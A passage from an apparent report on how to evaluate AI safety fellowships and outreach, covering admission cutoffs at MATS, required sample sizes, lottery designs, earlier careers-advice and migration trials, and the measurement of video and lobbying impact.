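| Fourth | 58% | 8% |
| Highest | almost 100% | 29% |

The cutoff seems to lie in the fourth group. About one in seven people from that group who reached the mentors was ranked, and about two thirds of ranked applicants received an offer. Crossing the cutoff may therefore have raised the chance of an offer by only about 10 percentage points. If MATS increased a fellow's chance of working in AI safety by 20 points, the share of applicants working in AI safety would rise by 2 points at the cutoff. Detecting that difference would take more than 9,000 applicants on each side, even in a simple comparison.

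The analysis gives a stronger reason to dismiss this cutoff, claiming that mentors essentially never ranked the lowest scorers who reached them. The recommendation reported earlier, for a firm cutoff at the 30th to 40th percentile, relies on this claim, but the data contradict it. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers 575 empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. These four groups included 33 of the 130 applicants whom mentors ranked, so a cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed about a quarter of them.

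MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the claim some support, as it reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who got through by the normal route. But those 14 averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the 892 rejected empirical applicants averaged 1.78. The 14 were far from any cutoff on this score and had probably got through because of another track. MATS also let some low scorers through for other reasons, such as a high mark in a coding test or a recommendation from a language model, and mentors did rank some of them.

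The line between the offers and the waiting list is more promising, because mentors thought everyone on both sides good enough to rank, and people above the line were much more likely to get a place. It is still not a clean cutoff. Mentors ranked their own applicants separately instead of making a single list of 189 people, so an evaluator would need to measure each person's distance from the last offer on their mentor's list. With about 100 mentors, many lists were probably short. Some waitlisted people may also have got in when others declined, so the evaluator would have to divide the difference in outcomes at the line by the difference in participation rates.

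Near-miss applicants may also get in the following year. About 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked people whose history is known. If many of this year's waitlisted applicants get in later, a comparison several years from now will partly be between people who did MATS early and people who did it late. Others will join different programmes. An evaluator could limit the effect of reapplication by measuring outcomes early, or by counting the months until each person's first safety job, which would suit MATS's stated aim of getting people into the field faster.

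### How many applicants a study needs

A single MATS round is too small for all but the largest effects. Suppose 60% of people would be in AI safety work at 18 months. For a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level is about

2.8 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the significance level, and 0.84, from the power. With 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list, the answer is 21 percentage points, and using 120 offers instead gives the same figure. To detect a 10-point difference, the study would need about 376 people in each group.

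An evaluator could add applicants who came less close:

| Compared with the 126 people offered a place | Number | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 63 | 21 points |
| Waiting list, with a straight-line adjustment for rank | 63 | 37 points |
| Waiting list and others whom mentors took further | 393 | 14 points |
| Everyone else who reached the mentors | 678 | 13 points |

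Adding weaker applicants to the comparison group makes the estimate more precise but brings back selection bias, since mentors had tested these people or read their applications and rejected them. The gain in precision is also limited because only 126 people were offered a place. Even an unlimited comparison group could not reveal an effect smaller than about 12 points.

The second row shows why a discontinuity design needs a bigger sample. It assumes a single ranking of all 189 people, with the top 126 receiving offers. Everyone with an offer ranks above everyone without one, so the analysis has to separate the effect of an offer from the effect of being a stronger applicant. Rank accounts for two thirds of the variation in who has an offer, which leaves one third for estimating the programme's effect. The study therefore needs three times as many people for the same precision. Letting the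 fitted line have a different slope on each side of the cutoff, or using only people close to it, would require even more people.

Five rounds the size of summer 2026 would be enough for a simple comparison to detect a 10-point effect, while the straight-line version would need about 14. MATS's earlier rounds were smaller, and other programmes, such as LASR Labs, are even smaller, which is a reason to pool applicants across programmes. A pooled study would estimate the programmes' average effect, but might reveal little about any one of them.

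A study that pools applicants should also compare each fellow only with near-miss applicants from the same round, because admission standards can change between rounds. A comment from someone at MATS, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, gives the programme's acceptance rate as 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Someone rejected in 2025 could therefore have been stronger than many people admitted in 2022.

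A small study is still worth reading if its authors report the uncertainty. With one round of MATS, an estimate of 10 points would come with a 95% interval from about −5 to 25. This would make a very large effect unlikely, but it would not show that the programme does not work.

### Noisy scores and fixed bars

Some people doubt that application scores are good enough for such a study, and the scores do predict performance only weakly. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts (the accompanying text says less than 25% for all three). MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found a correlation of only 0.05 in the 2026 round between the main score and performance on a research test designed by Anthropic, although only 87 selected people took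 the test.

Noise in admission scores mostly helps a discontinuity design, because the score only has to determine admission, not measure talent. If scores near the cutoff are largely noise, applicants on either side of it are more alike, roughly as if a lottery had separated them. Noise would be a problem for an evaluator who matched admitted and rejected applicants on their scores and assumed that equal scores meant equal ability.

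At MATS, however, mentors decided on the offers, and nobody has shown that their rankings are equally noisy. Mentors saw interviews and test results that the central score left out. They may also have stopped making offers where they noticed a drop in quality. If so, the last person offered a place would have been stronger than the first person on the waiting list.

Someone who has worked with ML4Good raises a related objection. Its bootcamps do not always fill a set number of places. If 15 of 100 applicants meet an absolute standard, the bootcamp takes 15, and if 25 meet it, the bootcamp can take 25. The cutoff therefore reflects a judgement about who would benefit, rather than the number of beds available.

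A discontinuity design works with either kind of cutoff. A standard that staff set before reading any applications is in some ways safer, because they cannot move it to suit particular people. But an assessor who knows the standard may decide whether someone should get in and then choose the score to match. Having two people score each application separately and combining their scores by a fixed rule would reduce that risk. The person who raised the objection also expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates and favoured following up people just below the bar.

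### When most of the impact comes from a few people

The same person had a more serious worry, that a discontinuity design would miss the effect on the people for whom the bootcamp mainly exists. In their experience, the best three participants in a bootcamp of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Staff rate these people highly from the start, so they are never near the cutoff.

Suppose a bootcamp adds four years of useful work for each of the top three participants and three months for each of the other 12. The total is 15 years, an average of one year per person. A perfect study at the cutoff would find an effect of three months and understate the average by a factor of four.

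The auditor of the 17 talent programmes replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety on their own. The programme would then have only a small effect on them, even though their achievements would be large. If the bootcamp added three months for everyone except the top three, for whom it added nothing, the average would be 2.4 months, and the cutoff estimate would be slightly too high.

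Neither side has measured the effect on the top participants, so the disagreement remains open. The reply is plausible for someone choosing between job offers, but less so for someone who needed a programme to find co-founders. A programme can use a cutoff study to decide whether to add places. If it is considering 70 fellows instead of 60, it needs to know the effect on the next ten, who are close to the cutoff. A funder deciding whether the programme should exist needs the average effect across all participants.

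MATS's records offer a partial way to study stronger applicants. According to MATS, even in the top-scoring tenth of the empirical applicants who reached the mentors, mentors ranked only 22 of 58 people. The other 36 had excellent central scores but did not get a place, so they could be compared with the 22. This comparison would require matching, which rests on stronger assumptions, because mentors may have had good reasons for passing the 36 over. A single round would give a very imprecise estimate, but several rounds together could show whether the effect seems to rise or fall with the score.

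### Permission to use the data

Applicants gave their information to MATS and other programmes for admissions decisions. Studying their careers is a different purpose, and under UK and EU data protection law a programme needs a lawful basis for it. The auditor suggests either asking past applicants for consent or documenting an assessment of the programme's legitimate interest in the research. Analysts would use records with codes in place of names and would publish nothing about individuals.

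Asking for consent could weaken the study if the rejected applicants who agree are mainly those whose careers have gone well. Relying on legitimate interest avoids this problem, but the programme would have to justify looking up people who may not want further contact. For future rounds, asking for consent on the application form would be simpler, since everyone would answer before knowing whether they had a place. Kairos is already building a consent-based database of programme participants and job applicants, which could make pooling data easier.

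A programme could also run such a study privately and release it only if the result were flattering. To prevent this, it could publish its definition of a relevant job, the follow-up date and the planned analysis before anyone looks up the outcomes. The person who classifies the jobs should not know which applicants got in, because they might be more likely to count a borderline job as relevant if a former fellow holds it.

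## Random assignment of places

Selectors choose fellows over near-miss applicants, perhaps for reasons that do not appear on the application form, and even a careful comparison of the two groups may not account for those reasons. If a programme instead chooses fellows by lottery, neither an applicant's experience nor their determination, which is much harder to measure, influences which group they join.

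Suppose 200 qualified applicants compete for 100 places, and 100 of the 200 would be working in AI safety 18 months later without the fellowship. Selectors looking for promise might give places to 65 of those 100 applicants. Even if the fellowship had no effect, 65% of fellows and 35% of rejected applicants would then be working in AI safety, a 30-point difference. A random draw would on average give places to 50 of those 100 applicants and leave the other 50 in the control group, so this difference would average zero.

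A single draw can still produce unequal groups by chance. If 55 of the 100 get places, the winners start 10 points ahead. In about 95% of draws, the gap is at most 14 points in either direction, or at most about 4 points with 2,000 applicants for 1,000 places.

*Sources of selection bias in evaluating social programs* (Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues, 1996) splits the usual measure of selection bias into three components. Two come from differences in recorded characteristics between participants and non-participants, and matching can reduce these. The third comes from unrecorded differences between people with the same recorded characteristics. Random assignment removes all three on average.

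Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of an AI safety course or fellowship. The closest trials concern careers advice for animal advocates and a scheme that helps Ugandan school leavers study in Germany.

### Four ways to use chance

| Design | What the organisers do | Whose outcomes it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among qualified applicants | Reject unsuitable applicants, then draw for every place | All qualified applicants |
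| Lottery near the bar | Admit the strongest applicants outright and draw for the last places | Borderline applicants |
| Waiting list | Accept everyone, but draw the order in which they start | All applicants, until the last group starts |
| Random encouragement | Keep the programme open, but invite or remind only some people | People who take part only if encouraged |

A lottery among all qualified applicants suits an online course with a limited number of discussion groups, because such a course attracts many suitable people and no mentor has to agree to work with a particular applicant. If a course has room for everyone, turning people away would be wasteful, so random encouragement is the better choice. The organisers could email a reminder to a randomly chosen half of a mailing list and later compare the two halves, including everyone who ignored the email.

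Encouragement needs a very long mailing list, though. Suppose the reminder raises enrolment from 10% to 25%, and the course makes the people who enrol because of the reminder 10 percentage points more likely to enter the field. The share entering the field will then differ by only 1.5 points between the two halves of the list. Detecting that difference takes about 44 times as many people as detecting the 10-point effect in a lottery where all the winners attend and none of the losers do.

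Randomly encouraging people to apply is an impractical way to study a selective fellowship. MATS offered places to about 6% of its applicants in summer 2026, so persuading 20 more people to apply would produce about one more fellow. A lottery among applicants near the admission bar fits better, because mentors can still choose the applicants they feel strongly about. Like a study at an admission cutoff, it cannot be used to measure the effect on the strongest applicants.

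One-to-one advising suits a randomised waiting list because advisers can hold only so many calls a week. Many clients have to wait anyway, so the organisers need only put them in random order instead of taking them as they come. But the comparison between advised and waiting clients ends once everyone on the list has had a call. A six-month wait is long enough to see whether advice changes people's plans, but usually not their careers. People who know a call is coming may also put off decisions they would otherwise have made, which would make the advice look more useful than it is.

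### Two trials of careers advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, a non-profit that helps people find work improving the lives of animals, ran two trials in 2020 and 2021. One tested an online course about effective animal advocacy and career planning, and the other tested a single advising call modelled on those of 80,000 Hours. Its paper *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes both trials. In each, the organisation invited a random half of the applicants to take part and emailed the rest to apologise that it could not offer them the service.

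| | Online course | Advising call |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About nine weeks | About an hour |
| Applicants | 321 | 134 |
| Invited | 161 | 68 |
| Took part | 120 did at least a tenth of it, and 42 finished all of it | 62 |

Six months after applying, people in both groups answered questions on four measures, including their attitudes and career plans. Animal Advocacy Careers compared the people it had invited with the people it had turned away, counting people as invited even if they never took part or abandoned the course after a week. The result is therefore an intention-to-treat effect.

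Neither service seemed to change attitudes. Career plans improved by a similar amount in both trials, but the difference was not statistically significant for the calls. The calls looked more promising than the course on the remaining measures. Animal Advocacy Careers called these results tentative evidence of positive effects. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. The samples were so small that, even if everyone had replied, the trials could have reliably detected only effects of at least about 0.3 standard deviations for the course and 0.5 for the calls (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary).

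Large shares of both groups never completed the second survey, and more people were missing from the control group than from the invited group. A reader who had advised on the trials pointed out that the remaining groups also differed in characteristics that people had before they applied. Random assignment should have balanced those characteristics, so the differences probably came from who chose to reply.

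Unequal dropout from a survey, or differential attrition, can bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed. For example, a course with no effect might have 100 winners and 100 losers, with 50 people in each group later finding relevant work. Of the winners, 80 reply, and half of them have relevant work. Of the losers, 60 reply. If these are mostly people who stayed interested, say 40 with relevant work and 20 without, the course appears to do harm, because the rate is 50% for winners and 67% for losers. If losers who found work elsewhere are less likely to reply because they feel no obligation to the organisers, the 60 might include only 20 with relevant work. The course then appears to raise the rate by 17 percentage points.

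The same reader suggested calculating bounds. One common method removes people from the group that replied more until the two response rates match, first in the way least favourable to the programme and then in the way most favourable to it. Suppose 80 winners and 60 losers reply, and 48 of the winners and 30 of the losers have relevant work, a 10-point difference. Removing 20 winners with relevant work leaves 28 of 60 and an effect of −3 points. Removing 20 winners without it leaves 48 of 60 and an effect of +30 points. The method assumes that winning a place never makes anyone less likely to reply. Even with this assumption, the range is too wide to be much use to a funder.

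Looking up applicants' jobs is a better remedy for missing or biased survey answers. Animal Advocacy Careers also used LinkedIn to compare applicants' jobs at the time they applied with their jobs 7.5 to 13 months later, and found the results promising. Someone who ignores a survey may still have a profile, and has no reason to change it to please the organisers. However, classifying the jobs took subjective judgement, and a year is a short time in which to change careers.

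The trials can't show which service works better. They assigned places at random among each service's applicants, but people had chosen which service to apply for, and those who wanted a call already knew more about effective altruism. To compare the two, the organisation would have to randomly assign a single pool of applicants to the course or a call. One person in the 2026 debate about AI safety programmes proposed the same design for fellowships. Every applicant in such a trial would get a place in one of the programmes, but the trial would show only which programme was better, not whether either is better than no programme.

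Running the trials halved the number of people Animal Advocacy Careers could serve, and it decided not to hold back half of its applicants again. It later sounded more confident about the results, claiming "an unusually strong body of evidence" that the course helps people change their plans and find relevant roles when it announced a new round (Animal Advocacy Careers, 2022). That may be true by the standards of online courses, few of which have been tested in trials, but it is generous, given that the results lost statistical significance on reanalysis.

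For placements, the organisation went back to judging cases one by one. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) reports a measure that adjusts each placement for its importance and for what would have happened anyway. One unit is roughly the value of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an animal charity. The organisation had credited the course with five units by the time of the report. From 2022 the adjustment is based on interviews with people who took the course and found such jobs, so it has the weaknesses of other self-reported counterfactuals.

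### The Malengo trial

Malengo is a charity that helps school leavers from poor Ugandan families apply to German universities, move there and support themselves. Academics from several European institutions are running a randomised trial of the scheme. Haushofer, who founded the charity, and Nerland, who sits on its board, have published early results for 318 applicants, 157 of them in the treatment group. The researchers surveyed 81% of the sample after the students had spent an average of 1.3 years in Germany.

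| Outcome | Control group average | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, including Malengo's stipends | $354 | +$967 |
| Monthly earnings from work | $312 | +$843 |
| Students' psychological wellbeing | — | +0.36 standard deviations |
| Parents' psychological wellbeing | — | +0.25 standard deviations |

The dollar effects are adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Effects this large can remain substantial even when a lot of data is missing. If the two groups had the same response rate, and the students who did not respond had gained nothing, the average gain in earnings would still be about $680 a month.

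Most applicants who lost the draw probably had no other way to reach Germany, so the trial compares groups whose lives went very differently. Rejected AI safety applicants have more alternatives, and an AI safety fellowship is unlikely to quadruple anyone's income. The effects of a fellowship are therefore likely to be smaller, and a trial will need more participants to detect them.

Malengo's approach to sample size would suit a fellowship well. Its first three cohorts had 7, 30 and 120 students in the treatment group, and the researchers plan to keep adding cohorts until the trial has at least 850 people. A fellowship with 30 places could likewise run a small lottery every round and analyse the results together after some years.

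The trial has found a gain from the first year or so in Germany, but it can't yet show what the degrees are worth. Haushofer and Nerland estimate from the credits earned so far that students will take 7.7 years on average to finish a degree, although they expect this to fall as newer students settle in.

### Dropout and substitution

In most trials, some people who are offered a place never take it up, and some who miss out find the same kind of help elsewhere. Both happened on a large scale in the trial of JTPA, the US job training scheme whose performance targets failed to predict its effects. Heckman and Smith (2000), in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, attribute the dropout to the timing of the draw, which took place at the local office before training began. A fellowship can avoid some dropout by asking applicants, before the draw, to confirm that they would accept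 a place.

The usual correction for dropout divides the intention-to-treat effect by the share who enrolled. For young men in JTPA, it turned a loss of $854 over 18 months into a loss of $1,356 for those who took part. The correction assumes that people offered a place who never enrolled got nothing from the programme. In JTPA, about half of them had received some help, though usually only a little counselling or job-search advice.

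Substitution, where members of the control group find a similar service elsewhere, is harder to deal with. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, studied people whom JTPA staff had recommended for classroom training. Among women aged 16 to 21, 58.6% of the treatment group received classroom training within 18 months, but so did 40.1% of the control group. The trial therefore mainly compared JTPA with other training in the same area. Heckman and colleagues argue that a programme may do no better than its close substitutes but still do more good than no training at all. This mattered because Congress responded to the trial's poor results for young people by cutting the youth budget from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

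To see how the correction works, suppose a fellowship runs a lottery and finds an intention-to-treat effect of 8 points on the share of people in AI safety work. Of the winners, 90% attended, and the rest did nothing similar. Of the losers, 30% attended a similar fellowship elsewhere. The lottery therefore changed whether people attended a fellowship for only 60% of them, and

effect of attending = 8 / (0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 13 points.

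This is the same division an evaluator uses when an admission cutoff doesn't fully decide who gets in, and it needs the same assumptions. The draw must affect careers only through attendance, and there must be nobody who would attend a fellowship if they lost the draw but not if they won. Even then, the 13 points are the effect on people whose attendance depended on the draw. They apply to everyone only if the effect is the same for all, or if people don't act on private knowledge of how much they would gain.

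The calculation also treats the two fellowships as equivalent. Let f be the effect of this fellowship and a the effect of the other one, each compared with no fellowship and each the same for everybody. Then 8 = 0.90f − 0.30a, and the answer depends on how good the alternative is:

| Effect of the other fellowship | Effect of this fellowship, compared with none |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 points |
| Half as large | 10.7 points |
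| Equally large | 13.3 points |
| One and a half times as large | 17.8 points |

An evaluator can't tell from the lottery which row is right, because the lottery didn't determine who attended the other fellowship. The evaluator would need evidence about that programme too, ideally from a lottery for its places.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. For young men in JTPA's classroom training group, Heckman and Smith started from an estimated gain of $334 in the following year, with a standard error of $511. Correcting for whether people received training raised the estimate to $1,883 and the standard error to $2,877. Correcting instead for hours of training gave an estimate of $693, and all three estimates are compatible with no effect.

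A funder deciding whether to pay for this fellowship should mostly look at the 8 points, which show what offering a place added for these applicants, given the other programmes available. The 13 points are more relevant to whether fellowships of this kind are worth having at all. A report that gives only one figure should identify which it is.

### The argument over a MATS lottery

In her audit, Thomas-Walters proposed following up near-miss applicants. A commenter with a background in global health went further, suggesting that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants for a single round. Following both groups for three to five years would show how much MATS helps and in what way. For example, fellows might find more jobs than the applicants who missed out, but not better ones.

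Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors choose the fellows. They volunteer their time, and he regards them as the programme's main clients. The best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. Good mentors also seem to be much scarcer than good fellows, so a weaker match would waste good mentors' time. Kidd added that the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that every cohort matters because very powerful AI may be a few years away.

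He also doubted that the answer would change much. It might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants or mass outreach, or help MATS staff decide whether to work on something else. His critic thought comparing fellowships with other kinds of work would be of little use unless those had rigorous trials too, and saw more value in learning how to improve the programme. Thomas-Walters replied that her own design, a study of past applicants, did not require mentors to take anyone they had not chosen.

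Kidd's objection is strong against a lottery among all qualified applicants, but weaker if mentors help to set up the draw. Each mentor could choose fellows as they do now until one place was left, then name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise. A coin toss would decide between them. No mentor would get a fellow they hadn't picked, and the evaluator could compare the two people in each pair, who had impressed the same mentor in the same round.

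In summer 2026 MATS had 63 people on its waiting list, so such a trial could have formed at most 63 pairs, and only if a mentor had considered every one of them as good as somebody with an offer. At that rate, it would take six rounds to reach the 376 people per group needed to detect a 10-point effect. In practice each round would produce fewer pairs, so the trial would need more rounds unless several fellowships ran the same draw and pooled the results.

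Kidd asked for faster measures, such as a panel of experts rating each fellow's research at the end of the programme. A panel could help, but it would also need research to rate from the applicants who lost the draw, many of whom would have spent those months in an ordinary job. Paying everyone in the draw to complete the same short research task could solve this.

Other people thought a lottery was unfair. One called it "ethically a bit savage" for a flagship programme at a critical point in someone's career. The commenter who had proposed the trial partly agreed, and said it would still feel wrong if the best applicant lost the lottery. People who run programmes often have such worries. Heckman and Smith report that the JTPA researchers approached over 200 training centres to find 16 willing to take part, and the centres that declined mostly cited ethics and public relations.

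When places are limited, a lottery admits as many people as selection does, so the dispute is about who gets in. One defence of lotteries was that the ranking among the top applicants, up to about twice the number of places, is probably mostly noise. On that view, ordinary selection already contains an unannounced lottery. Announcing it in advance would let people decide whether to apply on those terms, and might also reduce the influence of selectors' biases.

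Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher who had rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". However, someone who rates applicants for ML4Good's bootcamps could not recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth of its ratings who had gone on to perform in the top tenth. Both observations fit a process that separates strong applicants from weak ones but can't rank people of similar quality. If so, the draw should be among applicants near the admission threshold, where it can't exclude the best applicant.

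The same reply suggested giving losers a certificate to show that they had qualified and missed out only in the draw. This would be kind, but it would change what the trial measures. Part of a fellowship's benefit may be that employers trust its selection. If the losers can show that they passed the same selection, they share that benefit, and the trial's estimate of the effect will mostly leave it out.

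### Preregistration and blind coding

An evaluator who uses a lottery still has to make many choices, such as which jobs count as AI safety work and how to handle people with missing data. Two official reports on JTPA calculated earnings differently. For young women recommended for classroom training, the estimated effect over the same 18 months differed by nearly $1,000 between the reports and had the opposite sign. Heckman and Smith conclude that experiments are less effective than many supporters had hoped at keeping investigators from finding what they want to find.

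Publishing such decisions in advance, known as preregistration, is therefore as useful here as in a study of near-miss applicants. For a lottery, the plan should also specify who enters the draw and how the organisers will carry it out. It should name one main outcome, because each extra measure adds another chance of a false positive. Animal Advocacy Careers had four measures in each of its two trials. If the programmes had no effect and the eight measures were unrelated, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result about a third of the time.

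It preregistered both trials and recorded its predictions, which proved too optimistic. It then said that it had not thought hard enough beforehand about what the scores would mean, and that it still found the results impressive. It may have honestly reconsidered, but nobody can distinguish that from changing the standard after seeing the results. A plan that states in advance how large an effect would justify continuing the programme reduces this doubt.

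The reader who had advised Animal Advocacy Careers also recommended blind coding, in which an outside rater would classify the LinkedIn profiles without knowing who had won the draw. In a fellowship trial, the winners' profiles will usually name the fellowship, so an assistant would have to delete that entry before the rater saw them. The fellowship itself also must not count as an AI safety job, or the winners will appear to have benefited just because they attended. The Malengo researchers dealt with a similar problem by reporting students' earnings separately from the charity's stipends.

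## Experiments on outreach and policy briefing

Lotteries and admission cutoffs suit fellowships because evaluators can compare applicants who got in with those who didn't. Most outreach has no applicants. Anyone can watch a video about AI risk, and campaigners choose which lawmakers to visit, so there is no list of people who wanted the same thing and missed out. Organisations mostly report how many people they reached.

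### What a viewer minute contains

Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, including videos, has gone further than counting views. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compare channels by their "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" per dollar:

(views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost

| Term | Where the number comes from | Normal range |
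|---|---|---|
| Views and video length | YouTube's data | — |
| Share watched | Creators' own data, or an assumed 33% | — |
| Qa, importance of the audience | Judgement, with an average person as 1 | 0.1 to 100 |
| Qf, importance of the message and how well the video conveys it | Judgement, with an average Robert Miles video as 1 | 0.01 to 10 |
| Qm, agreement with the rater's own preferred message | Judgement | −1 to 1 |
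| Cost | Creators' figures or grant records, with unpaid time added and revenue subtracted | — |

The three judged weights can easily affect the result more than the data do. Within their normal ranges, Qa and Qf can multiply to anything from 0.001 to 1,000. Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety, had an estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch gave his audience a weight of 12, which raises this figure to 379 if Qm is 1. With the weight of 4 they gave the audience of the animation channel Rational Animations, it would be 126.

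Miles's audience was rated highly because people in AI safety usually named him first, and a few credited his videos with their careers. This is some evidence of influence, but it comes only from people who entered the field. One creator objected that Miles comes to mind first mainly because he started first.

The same creator also disputed the data. He estimated that his short videos produced 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, not the published 18. He said that Chen and Abramovitch had undercounted his viewer minutes about tenfold, and that his work had cost $8,000, not $24,000. The higher cost may be right, since their method counts unpaid work and he had included only the weeks covered by his grant. Even at that cost, his other corrections would give about 130 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He also reported that people watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts, far below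 the assumed 33%, and that some podcasts buy views through advertising.

Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 minutes for promoting existing videos on YouTube. Only the first figure is quality-weighted, which explains part of the gap. Mox, a workspace that proposed a fellowship for video creators, cited about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, apparently without weights, which is still well above the figure for promotion. But none of these figures is adjusted for what viewers would have watched anyway, which for many of them may have been another video about AI risk.

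The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in San Francisco for people who make content about AI safety, accepted 11 of more than 150 applicants in early 2026. It reports over 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views, and says that many fellows increased their reach and audience, often by a factor of two to twelve. These figures don't show how much a typical fellow grew. Creators who have just started working full time on a small channel might double their audience without a fellowship. Follower counts are public, so Frame could compare its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected, using monthly counts from before and after the programme. This would measure the programme's effect on audience size, but not whether larger audiences improve AI safety.

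### Lawmakers briefed and messages sent

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and more than 110 UK lawmakers belong to a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a threat to national security. Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

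The 200 lawmakers include some from other countries, so dividing 110 by 200 does not give the share who signed up after a briefing. Some of the UK signatories may also have held the same view before anyone from ControlAI met them.

ControlAI also says that it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords and that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Two of its staff testified at those hearings, so it was clearly involved. To judge whether the hearings would have happened without ControlAI, an evaluator would need to know who proposed them and what else had drawn that person's attention to AI.

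ControlAI says it has helped US citizens send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support a ban on developing superintelligence. Each voter has one representative and two senators, so if everyone wrote to all three, about 65,000 people took part. The messages average about 364 for each of the 535 voting members of Congress. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on such campaigns, reports that members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. At that rate, the whole campaign produced less than half a week's contacts per member, although a member who gets few other messages about AI might still notice it.

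### An experiment on beliefs about AI risk

Survey experiments can at least show whether a message changes what people say they believe. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that talk of extinction in AI safety outreach draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States.

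Participants were randomly assigned to see five news headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and the articles' opening lines in one newspaper's style so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely this was and how much it would matter.

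| Effect of catastrophic-risk headlines, compared with no headlines | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In the first two rows, the earlier figures come from Study 1; in the others, they come from Study 2. The effects on belief in a catastrophe remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, but they are small. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest did not move. On a ten-point version of the same question, the increase was 0.31 and was not significant after the correction.

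The fall of 0.42 is the only real sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the later estimate, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they saw. Hoes and Gilardi therefore provide fairly strong evidence against the claim that brief exposure to headlines causes distraction. Years of news coverage could have a different effect.

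### From changed answers to changed behaviour

Hoes and Gilardi paid people to look at headlines that many of them would otherwise have scrolled past. The audience for outreach chooses to watch, and the effect on that audience could be very different. Suppose a video about AI risk would raise concern by only 0.05 points among the 5% of the public who would watch it, because they are already worried, and by 0.29 points among everyone else. A survey experiment would find an average effect of 0.28 points, more than five times the effect on the real audience. Researchers could check for this by asking participants which of several videos they would watch, assigning the videos at random regardless, and reporting the AI video's effect separately for those who chose it.

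Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, and nobody who took part in one of the studies could take part in the next, so their results do not show whether the effects lasted a week. Researchers could test for lasting effects by contacting the same people a month later and asking the same questions without mentioning the headlines.

Greater concern does not always lead to action. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a review for campaigners by the head of an advocacy group, describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline worked with a climate organisation to email 101,451 people. Some emails had an extra paragraph about how climate change threatened the reader's food supply or health. Both versions made opinions more favourable to environmental action, but the food version cut petition signatures by 15% and the health version by 13%. Levine and Kline think the threats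 made people feel short of resources and therefore less generous.

In a later experiment with 100,708 people, a message about the current harms of dirty energy again reduced signatures, while one about the health benefits of acting increased them. Messages about AI catastrophe resemble the versions that reduced signatures, though the comparison with climate change is loose. A campaigner who tested emails only for how much concern they raised could have chosen the least effective one.

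### Letters from voters and briefings from lobbyists

Experiments on legislators can measure real political behaviour. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails from constituents, and estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. The legislators received an average of just three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, but each represented only about 3,000 people.

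Magee reports a sample of 120 legislators. With two groups of 60 and about half of each voting in favour, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The true effect could be much smaller than 20 points, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects.

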